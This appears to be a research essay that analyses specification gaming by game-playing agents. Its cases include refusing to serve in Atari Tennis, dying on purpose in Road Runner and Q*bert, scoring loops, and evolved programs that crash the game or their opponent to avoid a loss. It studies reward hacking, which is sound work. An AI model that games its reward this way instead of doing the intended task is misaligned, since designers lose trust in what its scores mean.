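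Negative rewards encourage an agent to end an episode early rather than prolong it. AIRL, a related method, uses a reward that can be positive or negative. Early in training, the classifier can easily tell the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly end the episode to avoid further penalties, instead of imitating the expert.

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) tested the effect independently in *DERAIL*, using two tiny tasks. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step is worth +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the best policy is to keep alternating in the first and end the episode in the second. The agents learned from expert demonstrations and did not see these rewards.

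Of three implementations of GAIL tested over 15 random seeds, two matched the expert when continuing the episode was best but did worse than random when ending it was best. The third did the reverse. An agent can therefore get a perfect score on a survival task because its reward favours long episodes, without having learned much from the expert.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias. It found that GAIL with the negative reward failed when an episode could end in several ways. Every ending stops the penalties, including those that don't complete the task. The paper argues that learning a reward for the end state doesn't solve this either.

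Together, these experiments are fairly strong evidence that learning agents respond to the sign of the reward, at least in small tasks and simulated robots where the agent can easily prolong or end an episode. They are weaker evidence for games in which stalling takes a rare or precise sequence of actions.

### Dying on purpose in Road Runner

Agents sometimes also end a life early when their rewards are positive. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and scores points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. Deep reinforcement learning agents are known to exploit the game by dying at a precise moment, which lets them repeat part of level 1, where they earn more points than on level 2 (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017, *Trial without Error*).

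The *Specification Gaming Examples* list gives a different explanation, that the agent kills itself at the end of level 1 "to avoid losing in level 2". In the account by Saunders and colleagues, the agent dies because repeating level 1 earns more reward. That behavior is closer to a scoring loop than to stalling, though each repetition uses up a life. It also resembles Mario's jump into the pit, since both deaths mainly move the character back to an earlier point.

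Discounting probably makes it more attractive to give up a life for extra points on level 1. The Road Runner agent used γ = 0.99, so the points it would miss by running out of lives 500 steps later count for less than 1% of their value. The extra points on level 1 come much sooner. Discounting can thus encourage an agent to delay a loss that subtracts points, and also to give up a life when the points it would miss come later.

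Saunders and colleagues call the dying exploit a local optimum, a policy that beats similar ones but isn't the best available. Level 2 takes agents a long time to master. They note that the game does give agents a reason to stay alive, but the agents never got good enough to learn it. An agent that could score well on level 2 would gain much less from dying.

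## Refusing to restart play: Atari Tennis and similar games

A player who is bad at Atari Tennis can avoid losing points by never serving. Bellemare and colleagues gave Tennis as an example of a game that might never end, because an agent could refuse to serve, in a footnote to their description of the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). The learning agents in the same paper had scores consistent with this behavior, as did some much stronger agents later.

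### How a point starts and what the scores mean

Tennis is a one-set match against a computer opponent. When it's the agent's turn to serve, play doesn't start until the agent presses the joystick button, and the game sets no time limit. An agent that takes no action finishes with a score of 0, which implies that the agent serves first.

The score is the number of points won minus the number lost. Winning a set takes at least six games of four points each, so the best possible score is 24, for a 6–0 win without losing a point, and the worst is −24. Random play scores between −23.8 and −24 in published tests. At −23.8, a random player wins about one point every five sets, which is less than 1% of the points.

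Pong, like Tennis, is a game of hitting a ball past an opponent, and random play loses almost every point. Bellemare and colleagues tried holding each of the 18 joystick actions for a whole episode. The best of these fixed actions scored 0 in Tennis but −21 in Pong, the worst score possible. Pong evidently puts the ball into play whether or not the agent is ready, so an agent can't protect its score by waiting.

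### Published Tennis scores

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, trained two agents on Tennis. One was Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, an early and influential deep learning agent for Atari. The other was their own extension of it, Rainbow-IQN. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, collected scores that other researchers had published, including those of IMPALA, LASER and GDI, which are all newer than Rainbow. (Fan is one of GDI's developers.)

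| Player | Training | Episode limit | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 5 minutes | −24.0 | Bellemare and colleagues |
| Best fixed action | None | 5 minutes | 0.0 | Bellemare and colleagues |
| Best fixed action with 5% random actions | None | 5 minutes | −0.3 | Bellemare and colleagues |
| Five simple learning agents | 5,000 episodes | 5 minutes | −0.2 to −0.1 | Bellemare and colleagues |
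| Breadth-first search | None | 5 minutes | −23.8 | Bellemare and colleagues |
| UCT search | None | 5 minutes | 2.8 | Bellemare and colleagues |
| Rainbow | 200M frames | 5 minutes, 30 minutes or none | 0 | Toromanoff and colleagues |
| Rainbow-IQN | 10M frames | None | −3.19 | Toromanoff and colleagues |
| Rainbow-IQN | 50M frames | None | −0.02 | Toromanoff and colleagues |
| Rainbow-IQN | 100M frames | None | −0.07 | Toromanoff and colleagues |
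| Rainbow-IQN | 200M frames | None | −0.03 | Toromanoff and colleagues |
| Rainbow, original version | 200M frames | 30 minutes | 0 | Fan |
| IMPALA | 200M frames | 30 minutes | 0.55 | Fan |
| LASER | 200M frames | 30 minutes | 12.2 | Fan |
| GDI, two versions | 200M frames | 30 minutes | 24 | Fan |

Where the table gives no episode limit, Toromanoff and colleagues still ended an episode after five minutes without reward. Fan assumed a 30-minute limit for papers that didn't state one.

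Researchers often put Atari scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. For Tennis, Fan uses a human score of −8.3, which is 15.5 points above the random score of −23.8. An agent that never serves scores 0, which is 23.8 points above random, so it gets about 154% on this scale and counts as better than the human.

### What a score near zero proves

A score near zero could mean that the agent never served, that it won about as many points as it lost, or that it served and then kept a rally going until the episode ended.

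Toromanoff and colleagues averaged Rainbow's Tennis score over 100 consecutive training episodes and got exactly 0 with a five-minute limit, a 30-minute limit and no limit. Rainbow probably wasn't playing evenly matched sets, because wins and losses would have had to cancel perfectly in all three cases. An agent that played no points would score exactly 0, as would one whose rallies never ended.

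The way Rainbow-IQN's score changed during training also suggests that it stopped playing. It rose from near −24 to about −3 after 10 million frames, reached roughly 0 by 50 million, and stayed there for the next 150 million. If the agent had been getting better at tennis, its score should have continued into positive numbers. In Pong it did just that, going from about −20 for random play to 7 after 10 million frames and 20 after 50 million. (Pong is an easier game, so this comparison isn't conclusive.)

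IMPALA's score of 0.55 is also close to zero. But an agent that never serves can't have a positive score, so IMPALA must have played some points and won more than it lost.

Papers report scores more often than they describe the behaviour directly. Bellemare and colleagues use the phrase "essentially refusing to play" for the policy that takes no action, not for their learning agents. They say only that in Tennis simple behaviour can avoid negative rewards, whereas earning a positive one takes fairly elaborate behaviour. Toromanoff and colleagues do say that trained agents learn to do nothing, and give not serving in Tennis as their example, but they do so in a single sentence and don't count serves. Their claim fits the scores very well and is probably right, but a count would be much better evidence.

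If that reading is correct, the simple learning agents learned to stall very reliably. Bellemare and colleagues trained each of their five agents 30 times and averaged the results. If even one of an agent's 30 runs had ended with it playing and losing whole sets, that agent's average would have fallen to about −0.8. The worst average was −0.2. So unless some runs won enough points to offset the losses of others, which seems unlikely for such weak agents, the agents learned to avoid losing in all 150 runs.

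### How a weak agent gets stuck

Toromanoff and colleagues explain the idleness by the fact that random exploration in Tennis brings much more negative reward than positive. Step by step, the agent gets stuck roughly like this:

1. The untrained agent presses buttons more or less at random. Half of the 18 actions include the joystick button, so it serves often and loses nearly every point.
2. Its value estimate for serving falls below zero. Its estimate for waiting stays near zero, because waiting neither gains nor loses anything.
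3. It starts to choose waiting. This is the right choice for an agent this weak, since wins and losses count equally and it would need to win more than half its points for serving to pay.
4. From then on, nearly all its new experience consists of standing still. It serves only when exploration makes it, and it loses those points because it hasn't practised.
5. The lost points confirm the low estimate for serving.

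Refusing to restart play can severely reduce an agent's practice. After 200 million frames, Rainbow-IQN was losing a net 3 points per 100 episodes. If it lost every point it played, it was playing only 3 points per 100 episodes, while an agent losing full sets would have played 2,400. An episode without reward lasts 18,000 frames, so the last 150 million frames of training, or 29 days of game time, would contain about 8,300 such episodes. At that rate, the agent would have played a few hundred points in that period.

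Not serving is a local optimum, like dying on purpose in Road Runner. To do better, the agent first has to play badly for a long time, scoring below 0 throughout. A frame cap ends the idle episode but doesn't solve this problem, because the agent faces the same choice between waiting and serving in the next one. For this reason, Toromanoff and colleagues argue that capping episodes in all games because a few might never end does more harm than good.

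Some agents get past this stage. LASER and GDI were trained for 200 million frames, as Rainbow was, and scored 12.2 and 24. They differ from Rainbow in several ways, so the scores alone can't show which difference mattered.

### Why agents missed the same option in other games

Besides Tennis, taking no action beat every agent that Bellemare and colleagues trained in Double Dunk, a basketball game, and Journey Escape, based on the rock band Journey. An agent could score 0 in either game by not playing, but the five learning agents averaged between −13 and −23 in Double Dunk and between −8,400 and −14,700 in Journey Escape. They used the same algorithm and settings as in Tennis, where they all ended up near zero.

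The likely reason is how well idling survives a few mistakes. Bellemare and colleagues also tested policies that repeat one fixed action 95% of the time and otherwise act at random, and reported the best one for each game:

| Game | Best fixed action | Same type of policy with 5% random actions | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 to −0.1 |
| Double Dunk | 0 | −20.3 | −23.2 to −13.1 |
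| Journey Escape | 0 | −10,694 | −14,731 to −8,441 |

The learning agents also explored by taking a random action 5% of the time. In Double Dunk and Journey Escape, an agent that tried to do nothing while exploring at this rate would have kept entering play by accident and losing points, so waiting would have looked about as bad as playing. In Tennis, the random actions did almost no harm.

The algorithm, SARSA(λ), would make this effect stronger because it estimates the value of the policy the agent actually follows, including its random actions. DQN and Rainbow build on Q-learning, which estimates each action's value assuming the agent makes the best choices afterward. In Double Dunk, Rainbow averaged exactly 0 at all three time limits, as it did in Tennis, so it may have found the idle policy that the older agents missed. But Rainbow still scored −645 in Journey Escape, so the choice of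 algorithm can't be the whole explanation.

It isn't clear why random actions do so little harm in Tennis. At 12 decisions per second, a policy that acts randomly 5% of the time takes about 180 random actions in five minutes, and about 90 of them include pressing the button. Perhaps the fixed action keeps the player in a position where a random press rarely starts a point. The best policy in Tennis may therefore involve more than standing still with the ball.

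Breadth-first search had a perfect simulator but scored −23.8 in Tennis, no better than random play. It looked only about a third of a second ahead, and a serve takes longer than that to lead to a lost point, so serving and not serving probably looked equally harmless. UCT, which searches promising lines more deeply, looked up to five seconds ahead. It scored 2.8, so it both served and won points.

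Search doesn't always find a way to stall more easily than learning does. The learning agents in Tennis had no simulator, but they lost enough points to learn that serving tended to lose them points.

### Doing nothing in Pitfall

Toromanoff and colleagues name Pitfall as the other game in which agents learn to do nothing. The player runs through a jungle looking for treasure and loses points to hazards such as rolling logs. The hazards are much closer than the treasure, so an untrained agent loses points long before it finds treasure. Random play scores −265 in their tests.

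The claim that agents do nothing in Pitfall fits Rainbow better than Rainbow-IQN. Rainbow scored exactly 0 at every time limit. Rainbow-IQN scored 0 after 10 million frames but −21 after 200 million, so it was evidently still moving around and getting hit.

Reward clipping probably makes Pitfall harder. Like many Atari agents, these treat any reward above 1 as 1 and any below −1 as −1, so a treasure worth thousands of points only offsets the loss of a single point. This removes most of the reason for a risky trip to find treasure, though Toromanoff and colleagues don't test whether it contributes to the idleness in Pitfall. They describe a similar problem in Bowling, where clipping leads the agent to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one. Clipping has no effect in Tennis because every point is already worth 1 or −1.

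More training isn't always enough to get an agent moving. In the scores Fan collected, R2D2 scored 0 in Pitfall after training on 10 billion frames, 50 times as many as Rainbow. NGU scored 7,800 with 35 billion frames, and Agent57 scored 18,756 with 100 billion. Both get extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which gives them a reason to move even when the game has only penalized them. They also trained longer than R2D2, so the bonus may not explain the whole difference. GDI won every point in Tennis, but its two versions scored 0 and −4 in Pitfall.

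In Pitfall, the agent stays idle to avoid small deductions from its score. This is stalling only in a loose sense, because no opponent is about to beat it, but the agent waits for the same reason as in Tennis.

### Idle agents in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. As in Tennis, the ball doesn't move until the player presses the button. Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents can easily get stuck for a long time because they don't press it.

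Waiting can't protect the score in Breakout, because a missed ball uses up a life but doesn't subtract points. An agent that never launches the ball gets 0, the lowest possible score. Repeating one well-chosen action for the whole game scores 3 points, according to Bellemare and colleagues, and random play scores about 1.5. Sitting idle is therefore a mistake in Breakout, whereas a weak agent in Tennis maximizes its score that way.

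Toromanoff and colleagues give practical reasons for the mistake. In many games the agent has to press the button again after each lost life, and it may not connect the press with the points that come later. The right action is also probably harder to find among the full set of 18 than in a reduced set. Getting stuck slows learning too, because agents like Rainbow learn from samples of past steps stored in a replay memory, and a stuck agent fills this memory with useless steps.

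A similar thing happens in Tennis once the agent has stopped serving, but there the agent first stopped because it was losing points. In Breakout, the two agents eventually solved the problem, and both scored over 170 after 200 million frames.

### A test to tell the two apart

The most direct experiment is still to retrain the agent without the penalty for losing. In Tennis, lost points would count as 0 instead of −1. Breakout has no penalty to remove, so the experimenter would add one by subtracting a point for each missed ball. In both games, the experimenter would count the frames between when the agent could put the ball into play and when it does.

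If a penalty causes the waiting, the waits should get shorter in Tennis and longer in Breakout.

The experiment needs new agents because an old one has already learned that serving leads to lost points. It could stay idle, since it would have to serve many times to learn that lost points no longer count. The new Tennis agents might not serve often either, because serving and waiting both earn 0 until they start winning points. The experiment should therefore check whether they learn to avoid serving.

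An easier check works on existing agents. Rainbow and similar agents estimate a return for each of the 18 actions, and an experimenter can compare these estimates while the agent is waiting to serve. An agent that refuses to serve should have an estimate near 0 for waiting and clearly negative estimates for the actions that start a point. An agent that hasn't learned what the button does should show no consistent difference. In Tennis, the agent that refuses should also serve often early in training and rarely as its losses accumulate, unlike the agent that hasn't learned what the button does.

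The experimenter should first check that the game is still running, because scores alone don't distinguish a frozen game from an agent that refuses to play. Toromanoff and colleagues found that an emulator bug regularly froze the tank game BattleZone and sometimes froze Yars' Revenge. After a freeze, even 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game.

### Passing in Go

The *Specification Gaming Examples* list includes a related case from the board game Go, taken from slides by Chew (2019). A reimplementation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned to pass forever if passing was allowed.

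Passing in Go looks similar to refusing to serve in Atari Tennis, but the rules of Go make it harder to interpret. Two passes in a row normally end the game, and the players then score the board. A program therefore can't pass forever against an opponent that also passes, unless the software omits this rule. If the opponent keeps placing stones, the program can pass repeatedly, but it will lose.

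Passing would work as a stall if the game continued after two passes and training scored an unfinished game higher than a loss. A program that lost most of its games would then benefit from passing for the same reason that a weak Tennis agent benefits from waiting.

If two passes did end the game, passing could be a way to win quickly rather than to delay a loss. White usually gets several bonus points because Black moves first, so White wins if both sides pass on an empty board. A program training against itself could learn, when playing White, to answer a pass with a pass.

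The list's one-line entry doesn't show which of these happened. It also omits the reward and the training method, both of which matter here. AlphaGo combined learning with search, so a close copy wouldn't be a pure case of reinforcement learning even if it really did pass to stall.

Banning passes would remove the behaviour but also change the game. Near the end of a Go game, a player who can't pass may have to fill in their own territory and lose stones that were safe.

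## Endless rallies, scoring loops and crashed matches

An agent can keep a game from finishing by refusing to serve, but it can also do so while still playing. Some agents rally without taking risks, some repeat a sequence that earns small rewards, and some have crashed the match. In some of these cases the reward directly penalises losing. In others the agent earns reward for something else, and staying in the game is a by-product.

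### Slow serves and long rallies in Pong

Unlike the Atari Tennis papers, *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) measured how long agents wait to serve, using Pong. Two DQN agents played each other, and the one that missed the ball always lost 1 point of reward. The researchers tried nine values between +1 and −1 for the reward given to the agent that scored.

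When the agent that scores receives +1, the game is ordinary Pong. When it receives −1, both agents lose a point whenever the ball goes out, so the best they can do is keep it in play. Tampuu and colleagues call this setting fully cooperative.

In the two-player game, the agent that has just scored has to press the fire button to restart play. After 12.5 million training steps, each pair played 10 test games in which 1% of actions were random:

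| Reward for scoring | Paddle hits per point | Steps before the serve |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.2 | 114 |
| +0.75 | 7.6 | 129 |
| +0.5 | 6.9 | 148 |
| +0.25 | 4.5 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 393 |

Each agent has four actions, so one that never chose to serve would still press fire by accident about once every 400 steps, or every 27 seconds at four video frames per step. The waits in the bottom five rows are around 400 steps or longer, and Tampuu and colleagues conclude that these agents had learned to avoid serving. In all five settings, scoring earned either nothing or a penalty.

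This comes close to the test proposed above for Tennis, but the researchers varied the reward for winning a point, not the penalty for losing one. The same algorithm learned to serve fairly quickly when scoring earned +1, so the agents that were slow to serve were probably waiting because of the reward, not just failing to find the serve button.

The agents served more willingly than the break-even formula predicts. If scoring earns 0.5, an agent should serve only if it expects to win at least two thirds of its points, and two equally good agents can't both do that. Yet the agents in that setting served after 148 steps.

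One likely reason is that they overestimated their prospects. In ordinary Pong, evenly matched agents should expect a return of about 0, but Tampuu and colleagues found that both agents predicted about 0.5 in most situations. They note that Q-learning is known for such overestimates. An agent that is too optimistic will serve when it would do better to wait. (Serving may also give an advantage, which would raise the chance of winning above one half.)

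Long rallies were much harder to learn than slow serves. With a penalty of 0.5 for scoring, an agent lost reward whichever side missed, but rallies still lasted only about six hits. They lengthened to 410 hits with a penalty of 0.75 and 655 with a penalty of 1. The agents kept these rallies going by moving to the top edge of the court and hitting the ball straight across. At the edge, a random action can push a paddle in only one direction, and the agent moved it back on the next step.

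They reached this arrangement only in some rallies. The average of 655 hits has a spread of 543 because some rallies could go on indefinitely while others ended early. Tampuu and colleagues report one set of results per reward setting, so some of the jump between −0.5 and −0.75 could be due to chance in training.

In the cooperative setting, the reward is meant to discourage missed balls, so the long rallies are what the researchers wanted and aren't specification gaming. The same penalty also leads to slow serves, which work against the researchers' intention because a rally can't begin until someone serves.

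A Pong rally can also go on for reasons unrelated to losing. The *Specification Gaming Examples* list includes a 2017 agent whose reward came from a learned predictor instead of the score. The predictor wrongly gave reward for rallies, so the agent could earn it by bouncing the ball back and forth.

### Defensive loops in simulated tennis

Long defensive rallies were an unwanted result in the tennis simulator from *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (Mohan, 2025). The simulator has no moving ball. A DQN-type agent picks from ten kinds of shot, such as a flat serve, a blocked return or a defensive lob, and the simulator randomly determines whether the shot wins the point, loses it or keeps the rally going. Each episode is a best-of-three-sets match capped at 750 steps.

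During development, episodes often hit the cap before the match was finished. Mohan writes that the agent had learned to avoid risk entirely and preferred "endless defensive loops". He blames the initial reward function, which made very defensive play optimal and penalized long rallies too little. He doesn't report how often matches ended at the cap.

The size of the penalty for losing a point may explain the loops. In an early version, each lost point subtracted 5 from the reward, and the agent chose the blocked return 87% of the time. Mohan doesn't say whether the looping agent had the same penalty. If it did, and each won point added 1, the agent would have had to win five of every six points to break even. An agent that won 55% of its points would reduce its reward by an average of 1.7 per point played. It could reduce its total loss by playing slowly, because fewer points would be played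 before the cap.

That would be stalling in the full sense, with the cap as the way out. It probably didn't take a single endless rally. In the published simulator, a defensive lob wins the point 6% of the time, loses it 5% of the time and otherwise continues the rally. A rally of nothing but lobs lasts about nine shots on average, and only about 1 in 300 reaches 50 shots. But many slow rallies can add up to an unfinished match. (Mohan changed the rally probabilities as part of the fix, so rallies may have lasted longer before.)

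After several changes to the reward and the simulator, the final agent won 98.2% of 500 matches against an opponent set to balanced strength, and 49 of 50 against a slightly stronger one. The 500 matches averaged 550 steps, well below the cap. Mohan doesn't report a win rate for the earlier agent that looped.

The final agent still played defensively. It blocked about 94% of returns and hit lobs on more than 60% of its rally shots, whereas Mohan roughly estimates that professional men lob on 5–15% of theirs. But the agent probably wasn't stalling, because lobs are also slightly better for winning under the published probabilities. A rally of lobs wins the point 55% of the time, compared with 52% for a rally of aggressive shots.

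The final reward gives the agent another reason to prolong rallies. The agent receives -1 for losing a point and at least +1 for winning one, but it also receives a bonus of 0.05 for each shot that keeps the rally going, whether or not it is in danger of losing. Mohan also lists stronger penalties per step among the fixes but doesn't explain how they fit with the bonus.

The 98% win rate is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because all ten shots are more likely to win the point than lose it. If we ignore the simulator's adjustments for things like fatigue and pressure, an agent choosing shots at random would win about 64% of points on its serve and 54% on the opponent's. The trained agent won 65% and 53%.

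These probabilities are hard to reconcile with the results of Mohan's simpler baseline agent, which used the lob for three quarters of its actions and won 1 match in 100. By the published figures, it should have won most of its points, so perhaps it played in an earlier version of the simulator.

### The pancake robot

A simulated pancake-making robot learned to throw its pancake as high as it could, which maximised the time before the pancake hit the ground. The *Specification Gaming Examples* list credits this case to Unity, which makes software for building games, and dates it to 2018.

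Throwing the pancake higher only delays its fall, because the robot has no equivalent of the pause button to keep it in the air. A pancake thrown upwards at 5 metres per second returns to its starting height after about one second, and one thrown at 10 metres per second takes about two.

Whether the robot was avoiding a loss depends on its reward, which the list doesn't give. If it got a reward for every step that the pancake was off the ground, it threw high to collect more reward, and the fall mattered only because it ended those rewards. If the only reward was a penalty for dropping the pancake, a higher throw would help only because later penalties are discounted. With γ = 0.99 and 15 decisions per second, an extra second in the air would shrink the penalty by 14%. The list's description mentions time away from the ground, which fits a reward for every step better.

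### Scoring loops in Atari games

In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives through mazes and robs banks. Toromanoff and colleagues trained an agent that learned that bonuses reappear when it changes level, so it took the same bonus over and over until time ran out and never reached a good score.

Agents showed very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. In Elevator Action, according to the *Specification Gaming Examples* list, the agent stays on the first floor and repeatedly kills the first enemy. In Kangaroo, it collects easy rewards on the first level and never tries to reach the next one.

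Like the boat in the lagoon, these agents stay alive to keep collecting rewards, not to avoid defeat. Episode length can also help distinguish a loop from a refusal to play. Toromanoff and colleagues end an episode after five minutes without reward, which cuts off a Tennis agent that won't serve. An agent in a scoring loop restarts that clock with every bonus, so its episode can continue until the game ends or it reaches their overall limit of 100 hours.

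They say agents find such loops quickly and then spend the rest of training in them. For Kangaroo, they blame weak exploration, possibly made worse by reward clipping, which can make reaching a new level worth no more than a small bonus.

Discounting may also contribute, although they don't test this. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point every 50 steps by staying in a loop, or 1 point every 10 steps on the next level, which takes 300 steps without reward to reach. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, staying is worth about 1.5 discounted points and leaving about 0.5. Leaving is better only if the agent can reach the next level in fewer than about 180 steps, or 12 seconds of play.

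Some loops both earn points and prevent a loss. In a 2019 pinball case on the same list, an agent moved the ball near a high-scoring switch without using the flippers, then nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over the switch. A pinball player normally loses the ball when it drains past the flippers, so the nudging both scored points and kept the ball in play. The agent's behaviour alone can't show which of these effects mattered, although the points are enough to explain it.

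### Dying for extra lives in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while enemies give chase. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent that collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy earned it a new one, and it kept repeating the cycle.

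This agent came from an evolutionary method that, in each round, created 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network and let each play one episode. It then combined the alterations of the 50 highest scorers, giving more weight to the best. The method selected copies by their undiscounted score over the whole episode, so discounting can't explain this loop.

In each cycle, the Q*bert agent gave up a life instead of avoiding the loss, then scored enough points to earn it back. Unlike the deliberate deaths in Road Runner, this cycle could repeat until the episode reached its cap of 25,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of play.

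The loop was possible because each episode continued after the agent lost its first life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues chose this setting to allow strategies that span several lives. Other researchers, including those who developed DQN and Rainbow, have ended training episodes at the first death. Under that rule, the first jump would have ended the episode and the agent would have earned nothing from the new life.

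Another evolved agent found a bug in the same game. After finishing the first level, it hopped from platform to platform in what looked like a random pattern. The platforms began to blink, the game didn't advance to the next round, and the score rose to nearly 1 million before the cap. The agent triggered the bug in only 8 of 30 test games with different starting conditions, and scored low in the other 22. The game stalled here too, but the agent benefited from the points rather than the delay.

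### How deleting losers makes a crash pay

*Rise of Atlantis* is a turn-based strategy game that students and researchers in Braunschweig developed. In *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games*, Salge, Lipski and colleagues (2008) evolved programs to play it, aiming to find flaws in the rules before human players did. Several programs evolved ways to crash the game.

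Evolution usually needs a score for each program, but here the programs only had to survive matches against each other:

1. The method started with 128 programs and matched them in random pairs.
2. After each match, it deleted the loser.
3. When only 32 programs were left, it bred new ones by combining and mutating the settings of randomly chosen survivors.

A match that crashes presumably has no loser, so the method deletes neither program. Salge and colleagues give this as the reason crashing was an advantage.

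A program stays in the population if it wins its match or if the match crashes. Winning therefore brings no extra reward, as with landing in the Lunar Lander task, and even a very strong program can't do better by playing on than by crashing. Weak programs gain the most from crashing. A program that would win 10% of its matches raises its chance of surviving a match to 100%.

Only a quarter of the programs survive a round. A program that crashed every match would always survive, so it would be four times as likely as the average program to become a parent. Its opponents would benefit too, since they also survive any match that crashes. If every program crashed every match, no more programs would be deleted and the round would never end.

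The selection rule therefore selected only for avoiding a loss, more clearly than in any of the Atari cases. But no program had to detect that it was losing. A program that crashed every match, including those it was about to win, would survive as reliably as one that crashed only when behind. By contrast, playfun paused Tetris only once game over was close enough for its search to find.

In the crash that Salge and colleagues describe in most detail, a program first let one of its heroes go hungry, which made the hero less efficient. It then used the hero to hire troops. The game calculated the number of people hired from the hero's efficiency, so a starving hero could hire a unit of zero people. When a person in that empty unit "died", the count fell to −1. The game removed a unit only when a death brought its count to exactly zero, so it never removed this one, and it crashed when it tried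 to simulate a battle with the unit.

Human testers would probably not have found this, because they instinctively avoid starving their own heroes. The crash may not have been the only reason the trick spread. Each undead unit also produced food and gold every turn, which could have helped a program win ordinary matches. Presumably, upkeep depends on the number of people, so a negative number turned the expense into income. Salge and colleagues don't separate the two advantages, and they don't report how many programs crashed the game or how often. One could separate the advantages by repeating the evolution with a crash counted as a loss for the program that caused it. If the programs still produced undead units, the income was probably enough to explain the trick.

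### Crashing the opponent and forcing a draw

A program can also crash its opponent instead of the game. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolving programs, describes a tic-tac-toe player that evolved to make invalid moves very far away on the board. According to the *Specification Gaming Examples* list, its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. They were probably trying to store a board large enough to include the distant square.

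How to classify this case depends on how the experiment scored a crash, which the list doesn't include. If a player that crashed forfeited the match, the distant move was a way to win, and it wouldn't be stalling because it would have ended the game sooner. If crashed matches didn't count, the move would have protected a weak player in the same way as the crashes in *Rise of Atlantis*.

playfun, the search program that paused Tetris, did something similar in an ice hockey game that Murphy showed in a 2014 video. The list's entry says that playfun was about to lose when it used a bug to make one of the opposing players disappear from the map, which forced a draw. It doesn't explain why a missing player led to a draw.

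If the match did end in a draw, playfun got a better result than it would have by playing on, whereas the Tetris pause only kept the game from ending. As in Tetris, though, playfun would have been raising the numbers it tracked in memory, and avoiding defeat would have been a by-product. Its plans covered 13 seconds at most, so it could have reacted to the defeat itself only near the end of the match. A single recorded game also can't rule out that playfun triggered the bug for some other reason and happened to be behind at the time.

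## What determines whether a learning agent finds the stall

Some of these delays appeared in a single run, while the weak agents in Atari Tennis seem to have learned theirs in many runs. Part of the difference comes from the controls researchers give their agents.

### Whether the controls include a pause

A learning agent can't copy the Tetris pause without a pause button, and the Farama Foundation, which maintains ALE, lists none among the 18 Atari joystick actions. The console also had a reset switch, which a player could use to escape a lost game. But according to the foundation's *Environment Specifications*, most interfaces ignore the switch and require a separate reset command to start a new episode. An agent using these interfaces therefore can't press the switch to avoid a loss.

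A Nintendo controller has a Start button, but an agent can pause only if its list of actions includes that button. A popular package for training agents on Super Mario Bros. offers all 256 combinations of the eight buttons by default, according to PyPI's *gym-super-mario-bros* page. Half of those combinations include Start. The package also supplies three much shorter lists of actions, which DI-engine's *gym super mario bros* guide recommends for making learning easier. The code of plangym, another software library, shows what they contain. The shortest has five actions: standing still, and running right with or without the A and B buttons. The next adds jumping on the spot and moving left. Neither includes Start, so an agent using either list can't pause. It can stand still, but the level's timer keeps running.

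Gym Retro and its successor, Stable Retro, cover many games on several consoles. According to Gym Retro's *Python API*, the library filters out "invalid or not allowed actions" by default, and the Farama Foundation's *Python API* for Stable Retro describes the same default. Neither page lists the buttons that the filter removes, but Start is probably one of them. Both pages show the filter turned off for replaying a recorded game, because a recording can contain any button press.

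Both libraries also start the game from a saved position by default, not from the power-on screen. The agent then has no menus to get through, so a designer who wants a small set of actions has little reason to keep Start. The program that paused Tetris, playfun, probably had Start among its moves only because a person had pressed it to get through the menus.

Buttons missing from the action set probably explain much of why trained agents seldom reproduce the Tetris pause. They can't explain all of it, since anyone can train an agent on all 256 button combinations. Such an agent would find the pause almost immediately but would have trouble staying paused.

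### Finding a stall and keeping it up

In games like Tennis, play does not start until the player presses a button, so an agent is stalling, or at least waiting, before it has done anything. Half of the joystick actions do not press the button, so an agent that chooses actions at random waits at half of its decisions when it is due to serve.

Random play almost never produces a long wait, however. A full second (15 decisions) without a press would happen about once in 33,000 attempts. An agent that learns step by step doesn't need to see a long wait, because one step of waiting earns nothing, loses nothing and leads back to much the same situation. An evolutionary method judges a policy by its total score, so it does need a policy that waits for most of an episode. Such policies are probably common even in an untrained population, because they only have to choose the same harmless action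 every time.

A pause is different because the same button starts and ends it. Suppose a game has 18 equally likely actions and one of them toggles a pause. A player acting at random then pauses after an average of 18 decisions and unpauses after an average of 18 more. It spends about half its time paused, but at 15 decisions a second each pause lasts only 1.2 seconds on average.

An agent that has learned to pause would stay paused much longer than one acting at random. If 1% of the trained agent's actions are random and 1 in 18 of those presses the pause button, each decision has a 1 in 1,800 chance of ending the pause. The pause then lasts 1,800 decisions on average, or two minutes.

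The length of the pause also affects how much an agent gains from it. Let q be the chance per decision of cancelling the pause, and suppose the agent loses 1 point as soon as play resumes. With a discount factor of γ, the expected return from pausing is

V = −qγ / (1 − (1 − q)γ)

With γ = 0.99, the results are:

| Share of actions that are random | Average pause | Time at 15 decisions a second | Expected return from pausing |
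|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 decisions | 1.2 seconds | −0.85 |
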